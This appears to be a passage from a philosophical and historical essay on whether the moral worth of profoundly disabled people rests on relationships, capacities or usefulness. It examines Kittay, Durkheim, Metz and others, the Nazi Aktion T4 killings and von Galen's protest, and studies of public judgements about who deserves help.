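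Pets raise a harder problem, because many people love their dogs as members of the family. Vehmas and Curtis answer that an owner who loves a dog still treats it as a dog, feeding it from a dish on the floor and throwing sticks for it. But these customs could change. Häyry argues that if relations alone gave worth, we would have to keep an open mind about pets. He suspects that Kittay first decides to include every human being and exclude every animal, then looks for relations that give this result. Martinič (2025), in *Evaluation of Eva Feder Kittay's Framework on Cognitive Disabilities and Moral Status*, wants to extend Kittay's account of care to other sentient beings. Delon (2023), in *Relational nonhuman personhood*, goes further, arguing that his cat is a person because she belongs to a community whose members can wrong one another. On these views, the disabled man keeps his worth,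 but it does not rank him above a well-loved cat.

### Durkheim on the sacred individual

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim also thought that the worth of individuals comes from society, but he was explaining a belief rather than defending a moral theory. He set out the idea in his 1898 essay "Individualism and the Intellectuals", during the dispute over Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish army officer whom a French court had wrongly convicted of treason. Some of Dreyfus's opponents argued that the army's authority mattered more than justice for one man.

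Durkheim argued that respect for the individual had become a kind of religion in modern Europe. Small societies hold together because their members share beliefs, customs and gods. As a society grows and its members take up different kinds of work, they have less in common, until almost all they share is that they are human. The human person is then the only thing they can all hold sacred. Because they honour each person's humanity rather than individual talents, a disabled man should be honoured in this way as much as a general. Durkheim also thought that a society that let the state violate one person's rights would weaken the last belief holding it together.

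If Durkheim is right, people have a strong social reason to treat everyone as sacred, whether or not they are useful. But he explains why modern people believe in the worth of the individual without showing that the belief is true. He also thought that different types of society have different moralities. In *Suicide* (1897) he discussed reports of peoples who expected the old and the sick to kill themselves, and explained the custom by how little the individual counted among them. On his account, a society that honours the individual could come to honour something else instead, such as the nation, and a disabled person would then no longer be sacred.

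### People without bonds

Worth is harder to lose on Kittay's account than on Durkheim's, because it depends partly on the past. The disabled man's parents are dead, but he is still their son. Kittay, quoted by Martinič, describes a social relation as "a place in a matrix of relationships" and denies that it requires an ongoing relationship between conscious people. If his parents' care gave the man his worth, neither their deaths nor his neighbours' indifference can take it away.

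A foundling whom nobody ever loved is a harder case. Kittay argues that infants who receive no care soon die, so everyone who survives infancy must have received some. But this shows only that somebody fed the foundling and kept him warm, which an overworked nurse may do for thirty babies without the devotion that Kittay thinks confers worth. If routine feeding is enough, it is hard to see how it passes on the nurse's worth. If it is not, some people grow up without the source of worth Kittay describes.

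Kittay discusses infants whose mothers abandon them to die. In a society like ours, other people would gladly have looked after such a baby, and Kittay counts their willingness as a relation that already gives the baby dignity. Even the mother might have been willing in better circumstances. But if nobody in the community would have cared for the baby, Kittay says that it was "not yet a bearer of equal dignity", although it may share in the dignity of human beings as a group. So where everyone rejects disabled infants, abandoning one would not violate its equal dignity, because it would have none. Häyry notes that practically nobody thinks people may kill healthy babies whose parents and community have abandoned them.

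Häyry adds that many real families are nothing like the loving ones Kittay describes. If she means that human beings should treat one another as a good family would, then cruel or absent relatives are no objection to her view. But the unloved person's protection would then depend on an ideal of how people should care rather than on care that anyone gave.

The bestowment view has a different weakness, which affects only people who lack capacities such as reason. They need the community to treat them as human, whereas Vehmas and Curtis base the worth of outsiders who can reason, such as foreigners or a persecuted minority, on their own capacities. If a town shuts out people who lack these capacities, others elsewhere may still include them, since the relation is to the whole human community. Vehmas and Curtis do not say how widely people would have to exclude someone before the relation ended,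 and they admit that it is "genuinely difficult to describe".

They doubt that today's society would withdraw worth from disabled people. They think the Holocaust and the mistreatment of disabled people in twentieth-century institutions changed Western moral thinking, and that it is reasonable to suppose moral beliefs are getting closer to the truth. But if people now see the truth about those who lived in the institutions, those residents had full worth even while society denied it, so their worth cannot have come from how society treated them.

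### The capacity to be reared as a person

These problems arise because Kittay and Vehmas and Curtis rely mainly on bonds that exist or have existed. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum rely instead on the ability to take part in a certain kind of relationship, whether or not anyone offers it. They want to explain why a baby has a higher moral status than a dog that can do much the same things. Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, summarise the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

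1. Ordinary adults have high moral status because of their sophisticated mental capacities. Jaworska and Tannenbaum call them "self-standing persons".
2. Someone who brings up a baby can reasonably aim to turn it into a self-standing person.
3. In a relationship with this aim, the baby's activities become early, incomplete versions of what adults do.
4. The ability to engage in such activities has the same type of value as the adult capacities, so it also gives high moral status.
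5. Nobody can reasonably aim to turn a dog into a self-standing person, so what a dog does never becomes an incomplete version of an adult activity.

The third and most unusual step is that a relationship can change what an activity is. If a girl and a cat press the same piano keys, the girl is learning to play because her teacher is guiding her towards music, while the cat is only walking on the keyboard. Similarly, when a father answers his baby's babbling, the babbling becomes the beginning of conversation. The baby's status requires only the ability to take part in such a relationship, so an abandoned newborn has the same status as one with devoted parents.

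The second step seems to exclude the two disabled adults, since nobody can reasonably expect to turn either of them into a self-standing person. Jaworska and Tannenbaum reply that an end can serve as a standard even when nobody can achieve it. A physiotherapist whose patient will never walk normally may still use normal walking to decide which movements to work on. Similarly, carers can ask what would bring a severely disabled child as close as possible to an ordinary adult life. The disabled woman's attachment to her mother counts as an incomplete form of an adult relationship. The man can form such attachments too, if someone gives him the chance.

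A standard like this makes sense only if becoming a self-standing person is part of the child's flourishing. Otherwise, carers could apply it to a dog. Jaworska and Tannenbaum consider two accounts of flourishing, and Timmerman and Fischer argue that both raise problems.

On one account, what is good for normal members of a species determines what it is for any member to flourish. Timmerman and Fischer object to this much as Lloyd objected to species norms. They imagine a girl called Anomaly, who belongs to a new species because the DNA she inherited from her human parents is so heavily mutated. Her mind will never develop beyond that of a two-year-old, which is normal for her species, so on this account she would rank below a human child with the same abilities. Her parents might insist on raising her as a person anyway, because she is their daughter. Timmerman and Fischer reply that if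 this were enough to give her a person's status, a dog could gain the same status because a dying relative had begged the family to raise it as a person.

On the other account, a being flourishes by reaching the highest capacities it has, or once had, the genetic potential to develop. Suppose, as in the discussion of Kagan, that a lack of oxygen at birth caused the woman's disability and a gene caused the man's. She once had the potential to become a self-standing person and he never did, so she would have the higher status. According to Timmerman and Fischer, Jaworska and Tannenbaum accept this result if this account of flourishing is correct. Timmerman and Fischer think it is arbitrary, partly because gene editing may one day correct a genetic condition like the man's. They also imagine a scientist who edits a puppy's genes so that it could grow up to be a person, then soon changes her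 mind and reverses the edit. It is hard to believe that having this potential so briefly makes any difference to the dog's status for the rest of its life.

### Metz and the capacity for friendship

The South African philosopher Thaddeus Metz starts from moral ideas common in sub-Saharan Africa. One is the saying "A person is a person through other persons", which means that people become good human beings by relating well to others. In *An African Theory of Moral Status*, Metz (2011) extends the underlying idea from character to the question of who matters. He rejects the view that only members of a community matter, because it would exclude hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement. He objects similarly to an early version of the ethics of care, in which the American philosopher Nel Noddings made moral status depend on the ability to respond to a carer.

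Metz holds that a being has moral status if it can be part of a communal relationship with normal human beings. In such a relationship, people identify with one another, meaning they think of themselves as "we" and pursue shared projects. They also show solidarity by helping one another for the other's sake and caring how the other's life goes. Metz says that this combination is close to what English speakers call friendship.

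On Metz's account, a being that can both give friendship, as a subject, and receive it, as an object, has full moral status, while one that can only receive it has partial status. If people do not know that someone exists, have false beliefs about him or find him disgusting, they may never befriend him, but he is no less capable of friendship and his status is no lower. The disabled man therefore keeps the same status even though nobody visits him, and a community could not lower it by learning to fear people like him.

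However, Metz gives the disabled man less than equal status. He holds that severely mentally incapacitated people can receive friendship but not give it, so they have a "middle" status, above animals and below other human beings. He ranks them above animals with the same abilities because human beings find it much easier to share a life with them. His evidence is that people do far more for severely incapacitated human beings than for animals. This is weak support, because people did much less for them in the large institutions that Vehmas and Curtis mention, and some owners do more for a dog than anyone does for the disabled man.

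It is also unclear who has middle status. Metz treats illness as an obstacle that leaves a being's capacities intact, but he counts a genetic inability to act for others as a real incapacity. If brain damage at birth is more like an illness, the woman might have full status and the man only middle status. Metz could avoid this by treating all permanent incapacity alike, which would give both adults middle status.

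Metz also asks, without answering, whether his theory gives cute animals a higher status than ugly ones. The same worry applies to people, since some find it easier to befriend a smiling woman than a man who hits out when anyone touches him. Metz could say that only large differences in the capacity for friendship matter, and that both of these people are well within the human range. But his theory still makes a person's status depend partly on what other people are naturally inclined to feel. Kai Horsthemke calls the theory anthropocentric and speciesist, and Metz (2017) defends it against these charges in *How to Ground Animal Rights on African Values*.

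Smith (2021), in *Learning from Profound Intellectual Disability*, also relies on a capacity for relationships but argues that it makes people equal. Her brother Travis does not speak. She describes a kind of communication that depends on what two people have been through together, so a sister may understand a gesture that a stranger would not. She means the ability to build relationships this way, and argues that one person can have it only if others do too. She contrasts her experience with that of the writer Karl Taro Greenfeld, who came to suspect that his non-speaking brother was unknowable.

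Smith's proposal includes both disabled adults if they can communicate in this way, and the woman's family could probably give examples of her doing so. There may never be such evidence for the man. If his carers change every few months, they may never learn what his sounds and movements mean, and may conclude that he has nothing to express. Other people might therefore need a relationship with him to recognise his worth, even though his worth would not depend on one.

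### The Euthyphro question about human love

Wessling's dilemma for Wolterstorff also applies to human love. Either a mother loves her child because the child has worth, or the child has worth because she loves it. Kittay accepts parts of both answers. She writes that only someone who already has intrinsic value is worthy of a carer's efforts, but also that caring relationships "at once confer and acknowledge" that value.

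If a child has worth before her mother loves her, that love may help the mother see the child's worth but does not explain it. An unloved foundling then has the same worth as anyone else, and we need some other account of where it comes from. If love creates the worth, the foundling may have none. This is a bigger problem for accounts based on human love than for those based on God's. Wolterstorff could at least say that God in fact loves everyone equally and for ever, but human love favours some people over others and ends when the people who feel it die.

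Perhaps a mother loves her child because it is hers, not because of its worth or in order to give it worth. This describes parental love naturally and explains why she would not exchange her baby for a cleverer one. But this reason applies to her and not to a stranger. Vehmas and Curtis, drawing on Kittay, try to extend it by pointing out that parents depend on hospitals and schools, so respecting the bond between parents and children requires a society to recognise every child's worth. They think this responsibility is greatest when the parents are absent, which would cover the disabled man. But if the reason for it is respect for the parents, a society that neglected him would mainly be failing his parents.

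On Metz's account, love does not create the man's worth, because he would be capable of receiving friendship even if nobody offered it. But we can still ask why that capacity should give him any claim on others. The most likely answer is that it makes sense to befriend him because his life can go well or badly for him. That would be a reason to treat him well even if friendship had never existed, and it is also true of every animal that can suffer.

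## What happened when protection depended on usefulness

In 1940 and 1941, the German government judged people much like the two disabled adults in our cases by their usefulness. Its doctors killed about 70,000 patients from asylums and care homes, and a patient's capacity for work mattered most in deciding who died. The killings show who lost protection when officials made worth depend on usefulness, and which objections worried those officials. They do not show which account of human worth is true, since people can ignore a true principle.

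### Binding and Hoche

According to *The debate about the »annihilation of life unworthy of life«*, on the website of Berlin's memorial to the T4 victims, the philosophy student Adolf Jost first called for a legal "right to die" in Germany in 1895. Jost judged the value of a sick person's life by both his suffering and his usefulness to others, and thought it could fall below zero.

After the First World War, the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche took this reasoning much further. In *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living* (1920), they asked whether some lives had permanently lost all value, for the people living them and for society. Binding compared a battlefield covered with dead young men to an asylum where nurses carefully looked after people whose lives he thought worthless. He concluded that the country was sacrificing its best lives and preserving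 its worst.

In *Die Freigabe der Vernichtung lebensunwerten Lebens* (full German text on Project Gutenberg), Binding insisted that nobody may break another person's will to live, however ill or "useless" that person is, and that nobody may kill a mentally impaired person who is happy. But he thought that people he called incurable idiots had no will either to live or to die, so killing them would not override their will. Under his proposal, relatives or guardians could apply for permission, and two doctors and a lawyer would have to agree unanimously. A mother who still loved her child could forbid the killing if she provided the care or paid for it.

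These rules would have treated our two disabled adults differently. The woman's mother could have saved her, but the man's parents are dead, so his life would have depended on whether a panel thought he was happy or wanted to live. Binding accepted that panels would make mistakes, but argued that humanity loses so many members through error that one more hardly matters.

Hoche surveyed German institutions and found that care cost 1,300 marks a year for each person. He estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 such people lived in institutions and assumed that each would live for about fifty years. He did not work out the total, which comes to 65,000 marks a person, or between 1.3 and nearly 2 billion marks in all. He also counted the buildings and the thousands of nurses who could have done other work. He compared defeated Germany to a difficult expedition with no room for members who had only a half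 or a quarter of normal strength, and he called the people in these institutions "ballast existences".

This reasoning applies to far more people than Hoche wanted to kill. A lucid retired worker who needs nursing is also a burden on an expedition, yet Hoche promised that Germany would never stop caring for people who were physically disabled but not "mentally dead". He justified this distinction with a different argument, claiming that the mentally dead have no self-consciousness and so cannot make any claim to life that killing them would violate. McMahan also gives self-consciousness great weight, but he counts the interests of people who lack it and does not share Hoche's contempt for them.

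Hoche also noticed that people who lose their abilities late in life often have relatives who remember them with gratitude, while those impaired from early childhood may not. He thought the two groups should be judged by different standards. The man nobody visits would therefore have been among the first to lose protection. Hoche dismissed the fear of mistakes, saying doctors could select the right people with complete certainty.

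### How Aktion T4 chose its victims

In October 1939 Hitler signed an authorisation for doctors to kill incurable patients and backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. The authorisation was never a law. Officials ran the programme from Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, and historians later named it Aktion T4 after the address.

The officials sent asylums and homes across Germany forms to register patients with conditions such as schizophrenia, epilepsy and "feeble-mindedness", and anyone who had spent five years in an institution. A form reproduced by GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents, required a detailed description of the patient's work.

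Three doctors each judged a copy of every form. T4-Denkmal's *The registration form procedure* explains that a red plus sign meant death and a blue minus sign meant survival, and that a senior doctor decided when the three disagreed. The programme registered more than 200,000 patients and killed about one in three. Buses took the victims to one of six killing centres, where staff suffocated them with carbon monoxide. Families received letters giving a false cause of death. Binding had wanted relatives to apply and a panel to examine each case, but T4 did not ask the relatives, and the assessors usually saw only a form.

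According to T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults*, patients who could work productively and independently were the most likely to survive. Those who could do nothing, or only simple jobs such as weaving mats or gluing bags, were in particular danger. Bedridden patients and those whom staff found disruptive also died at higher rates. Whether an illness was hereditary made no practical difference, although Nazi doctors had long talked about protecting the nation's genes. But the programme killed Jewish patients because of their descent, whether or not they could work.

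The most detailed evidence on children comes from one asylum, Uchtspringe in Saxony-Anhalt. Bremer (2024), in *Kinder und Jugendliche der Landesheil- und Pflegeanstalt Uchtspringe als Opfer*, compared the files of 232 patients aged up to 21 whom T4 killed with those of 110 who survived it. Staff rarely assessed the work of children aged ten or under. The main criterion for these children was whether they seemed educable, probably as a sign of whether they could work later. From about eleven, the main criterion was their work. Among those aged 16 to 21, 47% of the survivors had lived with foster families, where they usually worked, compared with 7% of the victims.

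Bremer could not explain every choice. Ten of the victims whom staff considered educable had also received fairly good work reports. Three young people diagnosed as "psychopathic" worked well but had a record of disruptive behaviour. Bremer concludes that merely being in an asylum was dangerous. The study covers one institution, where 27 of the "survivors" died before the war ended. Staff probably killed some of them.

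Usefulness was also easy to misjudge. At first many asylum staff did not know what the forms were for. Some understated the abilities of good workers because they feared that Berlin would take them away, and those workers were often killed as a result. Despite Hoche's certainty about selection, the programme therefore killed people who were useful by its own standard.

T4's statisticians recorded the killings as a saving. After the war, US soldiers found a register in a locked cabinet at Hartheim, a killing centre in Austria. According to USHMM's *Hartheim Register*, it records 35,224 people as "disinfected", meaning killed, in 1940. The programme killed another 35,049 in 1941, for a final total of 70,273. One statistician, Eduard Brandt, calculated how much food and money their deaths had saved. Twenty years earlier, Hoche had made the same kind of calculation about people who were still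 alive.

### Von Galen's sermon

On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, attacked the killing of asylum patients from the pulpit. Buses had begun to take patients from Marienthal, a nearby asylum, and he had reported the plan as murder to the police and the public prosecutor, who did not reply. *Sermon Delivered by Bishop Clemens August Count of Galen* (Galen, 1941) combines arguments that protect different people.

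It rests on the commandment "Thou shalt not kill". Galen said that God engraved it on human souls long before any state made laws, so Cain was already a murderer when he killed Abel. He also quoted the German bishops, who taught that nobody may kill an innocent person except in war or lawful defence. This argument does not depend on what the victim can do or whether anyone loves him, so it covers the disabled man. It would not persuade someone who rejects the commandment, and it does not settle how much care the man should receive.

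Galen's simpler, legal argument was that the penal code still punished deliberate killing with death. Hitler's secret authorisation had not changed the code, so the officials were criminals under their own law. But this argument would no longer have applied if the government had legalised the killings.

Galen then attacked the idea of "unproductive" people. A farmer may slaughter a cow that no longer gives milk, he said, because cattle, like machines, exist to serve human beings. The patients were "our neighbours, brothers and sisters", and he asked whether his listeners had a right to exist only while they were productive. Kant drew a similar contrast between things with a price and persons with dignity. Galen did not say what gives people this standing, so a listener could accept his point on religious grounds or because the patients were human.

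He then warned that if the state may kill unproductive people, "none of us can be sure of his life". Wounded soldiers and workers who had ruined their health would be in danger. No one could trust a doctor, and relatives would begin to suspect one another. Like the argument that self-interested people would insure themselves against disability, this warning gives even a selfish listener a reason to object.

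The warning that listeners could become victims themselves protects the disabled man only if the state cannot separate him from the people they fear becoming. T4's rules already allowed such a separation, because assessors could at first exempt patients with war injuries. A government could have answered the warning by promising to spare soldiers and retired workers, kept that promise, and still killed him.

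Later events supported Galen's belief that the category would grow. According to DÖW, an Austrian research centre on resistance and Nazi persecution, staff at Hartheim went on to kill between 8,000 and 10,000 concentration camp prisoners and several hundred forced labourers from eastern Europe who could no longer work. Elsewhere the killings spread to residents of old people's homes. These victims had little power and few people to speak for them. Most of Galen's listeners had no reason to fear becoming forced labourers, so his warning gave them the least reason to protect the people who proved to be in most danger.

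Galen also told the story of a 55-year-old farmer whom officials had taken from Marienthal. The man was always glad to see his family, and his son was fighting at the front. The story probably moved listeners more than any principle did. But it worked because the farmer had a wife and a son who loved him, so nobody could have told a similar story about our disabled man.

Finally, Galen compared Münster to Jerusalem, over which Jesus wept because its people had rejected God, and warned that God would punish Germany too. Here he treated protecting the weak as necessary for the country's survival, but he based the prediction only on his belief in divine justice.

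### How the regime, the churches and doctors responded

The document collection *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon* (1941) includes officials' reactions to the sermon. A propaganda official reported that Galen had accused the state of murdering wounded soldiers, though Galen had only warned that the principle of killing unproductive people would allow it. The official feared that the claim would spread beyond Catholics to Protestant families with someone at the front. Another official, Walter Tiessler, recommended hanging the bishop. Propaganda minister Goebbels replied that the regime might then lose the support of Münster, and perhaps all of Westphalia, during the war.

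These letters suggest that the officials worried more about the warning than about the commandment, but they are not evidence of what moved Galen's congregation.

Hitler ordered an end to the gassing of asylum patients on 24 August 1941, three weeks after the sermon. USHMM's *German Bishop Condemns the Killing of People with Disabilities* attributes the order to pressure from protests like this one. Supporters had printed and circulated thousands of copies of the sermon, and the authorities persecuted some of the priests who read it aloud. Other historians put more weight on the public mood, which had worsened as the war in the Soviet Union stalled and British bombers attacked German cities. The two explanations are compatible, because a government worried about morale has more reason to fear a popular bishop.

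Despite the order, doctors and nurses continued to kill patients with drugs and starvation diets until 1945. These killings were spread over many institutions, where they attracted less attention. Historians estimate that the Nazi "euthanasia" programmes killed more than 200,000 people within the Reich alone. Public protest therefore helped to stop the more visible killings but did much less to protect patients from the less visible ones.

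Other clergy also protested. In *Letter from Bishop of Limburg to the Reich Minister of Justice*, Hilfrich (1941) asked the minister to prevent further breaches of the Fifth Commandment, which in the Catholic numbering prohibits killing. But religious teaching did not reliably protect patients, even in religious institutions. In November 1941 the authorities moved 175 women out of a Protestant institution at Rickling, in northern Germany. In *Überlebenswahrscheinlichkeits-Analyse und statistischer Tötungsnachweis*, Heesch used survival statistics to show that staff at the receiving asylum killed patients. Heesch also compared the women's chances of survival by their ability to work, need for care and behaviour.

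The commandment Galen invoked covered every innocent person, but he did not protest as publicly for some of the regime's victims as for others. In September 1941 he endorsed Hitler's war against what he called "Judeo-Bolshevism".

Doctors had the most direct control over the patients' lives. T4 recruited about forty assessors, most of them successful psychiatrists, and some asylum directors, without waiting for orders, proposed cutting disabled patients' food. Families had much less power. In a parallel programme for disabled children, officials promised parents new treatments and threatened to take custody if they refused. Relatives who asked questions, as the farmer's family did, often learned only that the patient had gone.

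Almost all Germans still belonged to a church in 1939, so this history does not support the claim that respect for rights fades only when religious belief does. But the commandment gave Galen a reason to speak when he might have been killed for it, and his position as bishop gave him an audience that few secular critics of the regime still had.

### Whom the public thinks deserves help today

Modern research suggests that the public does not judge people by usefulness alone. The Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot identified five criteria that people use to decide who deserves help:

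- Control is how far people are responsible for their own need.
- Need is how badly off they are.
- Identity is how much they seem to be "one of us".
- Attitude is whether they seem grateful and cooperative.
- Reciprocity is whether they have contributed in the past or may contribute later.

In *Who should get what, and why?* (2000), van Oorschot analysed a national Dutch survey and found that control, meaning whether people are responsible for their own need, mattered most in judging who deserves support. This favours the disabled man, who is not responsible for his condition. Reciprocity, meaning what someone has contributed or can contribute in return, counts against him. Identity, meaning whether people see him as one of their own, may also count against him if they never meet him.

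Van Oorschot's *Making the difference in social Europe* (2006) used the 1999–2000 European Values Study, which asked people in 23 countries how concerned they were about the living conditions of several groups. The ranking was much the same everywhere, with old people first, sick and disabled people close behind, then unemployed people, and immigrants last. People who cannot work therefore rank well above people who could work but have no job. Because the survey put sick and disabled people in one group, it cannot show whether respondents would feel as much concern for someone who has never worked as for an injured builder. Respondents who said they were concerned may also have been unwilling to pay higher taxes to help.

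*Crowding Out Culture* (2014), an experiment by the political scientists Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen, gives better evidence of cause and effect. They surveyed about a thousand people in Denmark and a thousand in the United States, and randomly varied how they described a man on welfare. Some respondents read that he was healthy but had never had a regular job and did not want one. Others read that he had always worked until he was injured at work, and wanted to return. Danes supported welfare much more than Americans when given no such details, but the two nations gave similar answers when given either description, and both strongly favoured the injured man.

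The injured man was blameless, had contributed and was eager to work, so the experiment cannot show which of these led people to support him. The disabled man in our example is also blameless, but he has never worked and cannot say that he wants to.

### Religion and support for dependent people

*Religion and Preferences for Social Insurance* (Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, 2006) used survey data from several countries and found that religious people preferred lower levels of social insurance than secular people did. Countries with more religious populations also tended to spend less on it. This is the opposite of what one might expect if belief in God made people protect those who depend on others. Scheve and Stasavage suggest that faith helps people cope with misfortune, so they feel less need for the state to insure them.

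These findings are only correlations. Generous states may weaken religion by taking over what churches used to provide, or wealth may affect both. Religious people may also prefer to help through charities, which spending figures leave out. And support for unemployment or sickness insurance is weak evidence of how a society cares for someone with a profound intellectual disability. Sweden, one of the least religious countries in Europe, passed a law in 1993 that gives people with intellectual disabilities a right to personal support. A largely secular country can therefore protect them by law, but secular beliefs may not be the reason Sweden did so, since centuries of Lutheranism also shaped its institutions.

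Experiments on religion can separate cause from correlation, but they test something narrower than belief about human worth. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to speak about the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger, and the others about careers. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those slightly rushed and 10% of those who were late.

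Ten of the 19 students preparing a talk on the parable helped, against six of the other 21, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that hurry can keep people from acting on good intentions, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect of the parable. All the students were religious, so the experiment does not compare believers with unbelievers.

Azim Shariff and colleagues combined 93 experiments with 11,653 participants in *Religious Priming* (2016). The experiments reminded some people of religion, for example by having them unscramble sentences containing religious words, and then measured behaviour such as generosity and honesty. The reminders affected religious participants but had no reliable effect on others. A large 2015 replication of one of the best-known experiments found that the reminders did not make people share more money. Even if the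 effect is real, sharing a few dollars with a stranger is very different from paying for decades of care.

None of these studies asked people what they thought gave human life its worth and then observed how they treated someone who could never repay them. A direct test would have to compare people who hold different views, such as that worth comes from God's love, from reason or from mutual advantage, while holding their other beliefs and circumstances constant. No study appears to have done this, so the claim that one account of human worth makes people behave better than another remains untested.
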